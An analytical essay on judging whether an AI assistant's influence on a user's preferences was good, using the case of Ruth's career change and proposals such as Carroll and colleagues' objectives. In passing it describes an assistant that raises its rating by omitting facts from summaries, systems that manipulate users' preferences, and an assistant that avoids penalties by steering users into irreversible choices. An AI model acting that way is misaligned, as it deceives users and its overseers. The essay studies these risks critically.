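Writing standards down can also change them. *Constructive Alignment* notes that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Ruth's list will probably favor teaching more if the assistant asks what would make her work meaningful than if it asks what she needs from a job. It would be safer for someone else to write the questions and for Ruth to answer them before the assistant recommends anything. Even then, she may already have started adjusting to a change she expects, as students did when they read that a tuition increase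 was likely.

### Asking people with no stake in the decision

Ruth has reason to defend her career change because she chose it and her new life depends on it. A career counselor who has never met her doesn't have that reason, and could judge the change using Ruth's written standards and a record of her pay, hours and health. The counselor might be even more impartial if the record described both careers without revealing which one Ruth had chosen, though the description of the career she didn't choose would be partly guesswork.

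The counselor also knows much less than Ruth about what her days are like. Outsiders can be badly wrong about other people's lives, as non-disabled people often are when they estimate disabled people's quality of life. A counselor who cares a lot about salaries might rate Ruth's move lower because of a drop in pay that she hardly notices.

One compromise is for the counselor to check whether Ruth's income fell and whether the assistant had told her the truth about teachers' pay, and for Ruth to decide how much these things matter. This would reveal losses she had forgotten or never noticed, but it wouldn't help if she knew about a loss and had talked herself out of minding it.

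Outside judges can also be influenced. If the counselor sees only the assistant's summary of Ruth's new life, the assistant can improve its rating by leaving things out. Training an assistant on the counselor's ratings would reward it for these omissions.

### Comparing people who got different advice

Nobody can observe whether Ruth would have approved of her career if she had stayed in accounting, but the assistant's developer may have thousands of users like her. The developer could randomly set the assistant to encourage a career change for half of them and to stay neutral for the rest. If 88% of each group later approved of their careers, the first group's approval would not show that the encouragement had helped.

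The comparison removes whatever approval people would have given to either outcome, but it needs a lot of people. Suppose encouragement leads only one user in ten to change careers, and that changing raises those users' approval by half a standard deviation. Average approval in the two groups will differ by 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the developer would need about 6,300 people in each group.

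Experimenting with people's careers also raises an ethical problem. The people who let a coin toss guide their decisions had volunteered, but Ruth might be angry to learn that the assistant encouraged her because of a random number. The developer would need users' consent and should test only advice it has reason to think acceptable.

Even a large, fair experiment can favor the wrong advice. A career change is harder to reverse than staying put, so acceptance alone may raise people's approval of it more. The developer could partly guard against this by also comparing earnings and debts.

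For a single user, the closest substitute is Howard's method of predicting how the person would feel in every relevant future. If Ruth would be glad either way, her expected gladness gives the assistant no reason to recommend teaching.

### Asking while people can still go back

Ruth could take six months' leave and work as a teaching assistant before she decides. If someone asked her in the fifth month whether she liked the job, she would have less need to persuade herself that she did, because she could still return to accounting.

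If people in Stockholm became more accepting of the congestion charge because it was permanent, the lower support during the trial better reflects what they thought of the charge itself.

Offering people a real chance to reverse a decision would reveal more than asking whether they approve of it. If Ruth's old firm offers her the same job at the same pay and she turns it down, she is giving up something real. But the firm has to keep the job open for her, which costs money, and some decisions, such as having a child, can't have a trial period.

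Early answers may also be too negative. In the experiments on reversible choices, people who could still change their minds tended to notice the faults of what they had chosen. Ruth might do the same, and six months may be too short for her to learn to manage a class.

Being allowed to go back doesn't remove all the pressure to approve. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people who have invested in a failing course of action are more likely to persist with it, even when they would do better to stop. By the fifth month, Ruth may have paid for a training course and told her friends that she is becoming a teacher. Asking her in the first month as well would show whether her approval had risen, but not whether it rose because she had learned something or only because she had become more committed.

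### Giving more weight to disapproval

If people tend to accept whatever happens to them, someone who still disapproves probably has a strong reason. The following made-up numbers show how career changes might turn out.

| | Later approve | Later disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Good career changes | 95% | 5% |
| Bad career changes | 70% | 30% |

Suppose also that half of all career changes are good. When someone approves of her change, the chance that it was good rises only from 50% to 58%, because most people whose changes were bad also approve. When someone disapproves, the chance that her change was bad rises from 50% to 86%. An 80% approval rate may therefore be more worrying than it looks.

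Resentment weakens this evidence. If Ruth finds out that the assistant had been steering her, she may condemn teaching as a career along with the steering. If such resentment raised disapproval to 20% for good changes and 40% for bad ones, the chance that a disapproving person's change was bad would be only 67%. Asking separate questions about the career and the advice might help, although an angry person may not answer them independently.

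Circumstances can also change after the decision. In a recession, Ruth might be unhappy with any job, and a comparison group would show this because accountants' ratings would fall too. If the government cut only teachers' pay, her disapproval would be justified, but it wouldn't show that the advice was bad when she received it. People may also become less content because they have learned to expect more, as the women in Andhra Pradesh did.

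Giving disapproval more weight makes sense for interpreting a survey, but it is risky as a training goal. If a developer heavily penalized the assistant for every user who later disapproved, the assistant could reduce the penalty either by giving better advice or by steering people into decisions they can't undo.

### Limiting how an AI system may change people

The practical changes improve the evidence about whether Ruth is better off. Carroll and colleagues instead consider changing what the AI system maximizes. Under the final-reward objective, the system can score higher by changing people so that they will rate it highly. Three of the alternatives they compare are meant to prevent this.

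Under the first, called natural shifts, the system uses the preferences people would have had without it. Suppose that if Ruth had never talked to the assistant, she would have an 80% chance of still caring most about security in two years and a 20% chance of caring most about meaningful work instead. She would rate the two careers as follows.

| What Ruth cares about most | Accounting | Teaching |
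|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 | 2 |
| Meaningful work | 4 | 9 |

Accounting scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4, or 5.6, and teaching scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9, or 3.4, so the assistant would recommend accounting. It couldn't raise the score for teaching by making Ruth care more about meaningful work, because the 80% and 20% describe her life without the assistant.

In practice, nobody knows what those percentages are. The calculation also treats a 9 from one version of Ruth as comparable with a 6 from the other, which von Weizsäcker would dispute. The preferences people would have had anyway also aren't always good for them. Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. He would have kept that dream if the system had left him alone, so a system that follows it would still push him into poetry.

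The second objective lets the system maximize people's ratings as events happen, but only in ways that leave their preferences developing as they would have without it. This protects Derek. But if teaching would change what Ruth values, the assistant can't recommend it, even if she wants to change. A therapy chatbot couldn't help Charlie question his unhealthy ways of thinking. In most of the paper's examples, the system can comply with this rule only by doing nothing.

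The third objective allows the system to influence a person only through policies that Carroll and colleagues call "unambiguously desirable." A policy qualifies if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among these policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another.

This rule compares each version's ratings only with that version's other ratings, so a 9 from one version of Ruth doesn't have to mean the same as a 9 from another. It also cancels any acceptance boost that raises all of a person's ratings equally. For example, the person whose ratings all rise by 20 points after being influenced still rates being left alone 5 points higher, so the system must leave them alone.

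The problem is that a single version of Bob can veto any policy except inaction. Over n steps, ordinary Bob rates inaction at 10n. Each step of conspiracy theories replaces a 10 with a −100, so he would reject a policy with even one such step. Bob the conspiracy theorist would rate inaction at −100n, but he can't veto it, because a policy only has to be at least as good as inaction, and inaction is always as good as itself.

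That seems right for Bob, but Diana has the same ratings, so the rule would stop her AI trainer from ever nudging her to exercise. The Ruth who values security would also veto teaching. If Ruth's workplace were abusive, a version of her who had resigned herself to it could stop the assistant from encouraging her to leave, even though the rule is meant to guard against that kind of acceptance.

The veto also becomes more restrictive as the system becomes more persuasive. A more persuasive system can produce more states of mind in a person, so it has more versions of that person to satisfy, including some that would exist only if it manipulated the person.

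Inaction can be harmful too. An assistant that refuses to discuss Ruth's career leaves her bored at work, and Anthropic warns in its constitution for Claude that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". Sometimes it is also hard to say what would count as inaction. Mary's employer, for example, has to make some health plan the default. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. Otherwise, somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic that this is possible, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

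### Endorsement on reflection

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says that people's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Writing code for someone is fine if they don't want to learn to write it themselves, but it may not be if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other support too.

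According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the constitution directly shapes the model's behavior, so the meaning of the phrase has practical consequences. Anthropic expects to revise the constitution, but the January version still seems to be in force, since the copy on Anthropic's website in late November 2026 opened with the same preface.

The standard excludes approval that people would withdraw after some thought. But if Anthropic applied it to Ruth's career change, it would have to decide whose reflection counts, because her husband may now be paying most of the mortgage. Howard imagines a man named John who is glad that his friends threw him a surprise party, although it overshadowed the dinner his husband had been planning. John's gladness may show that his friends treated him acceptably, but not that they treated his husband acceptably. Ruth's endorsement likewise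 doesn't show that her career change was acceptable to impose on her husband.

When Ruth reflects also matters. She might have rejected teaching when she cared most about security, and might endorse it now because teaching changed what she cares about. *Constructive Alignment* requires AI systems to influence people only in ways they would reflectively endorse, but it judges endorsement by the preferences they end up with, so it has much of the same problem as final ratings. Requiring Ruth's endorsement both before and after the change would be safer, but would rule out good changes that she could appreciate only afterwards.

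She would also need to know, at a minimum, what teachers earn, how many quit and whether the assistant had been steering her. Ideally she would also know how her life in accounting would have gone, but nobody can tell her that. The philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer would have to know and perceive everything, a state Carroll and colleagues doubt anyone could reach. Their Derek example also shows that even if the assistant correctly guessed what an ideal Ruth would want, acting on that guess could turn her into someone who disagrees with the ideal Ruth.

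Another option is to help the real Ruth reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes that a language model guide people through a conversation about their values, because preferences often form only when people think about them. It cites evidence that people state more stable preferences after considering trade-offs or other points of view. But a stable preference can still be a rationalization. If the assistant that recommended teaching also led the conversation, Ruth might talk herself into agreeing, much as students favored a tuition increase more after writing an essay supporting it. A different system could lead the conversation instead and also ask her to make the best case for accounting.

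The constitution also contains standards that don't depend on what Ruth would endorse. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest, to avoid flattery and manipulation, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. A reviewer could check much of this by reading the conversation the next day. The assistant treated Ruth well if it told her what teachers earn, suggested a trial period and left the decision to her, and badly if it hid the pay cut, whether she comes to love teaching or regret the move.
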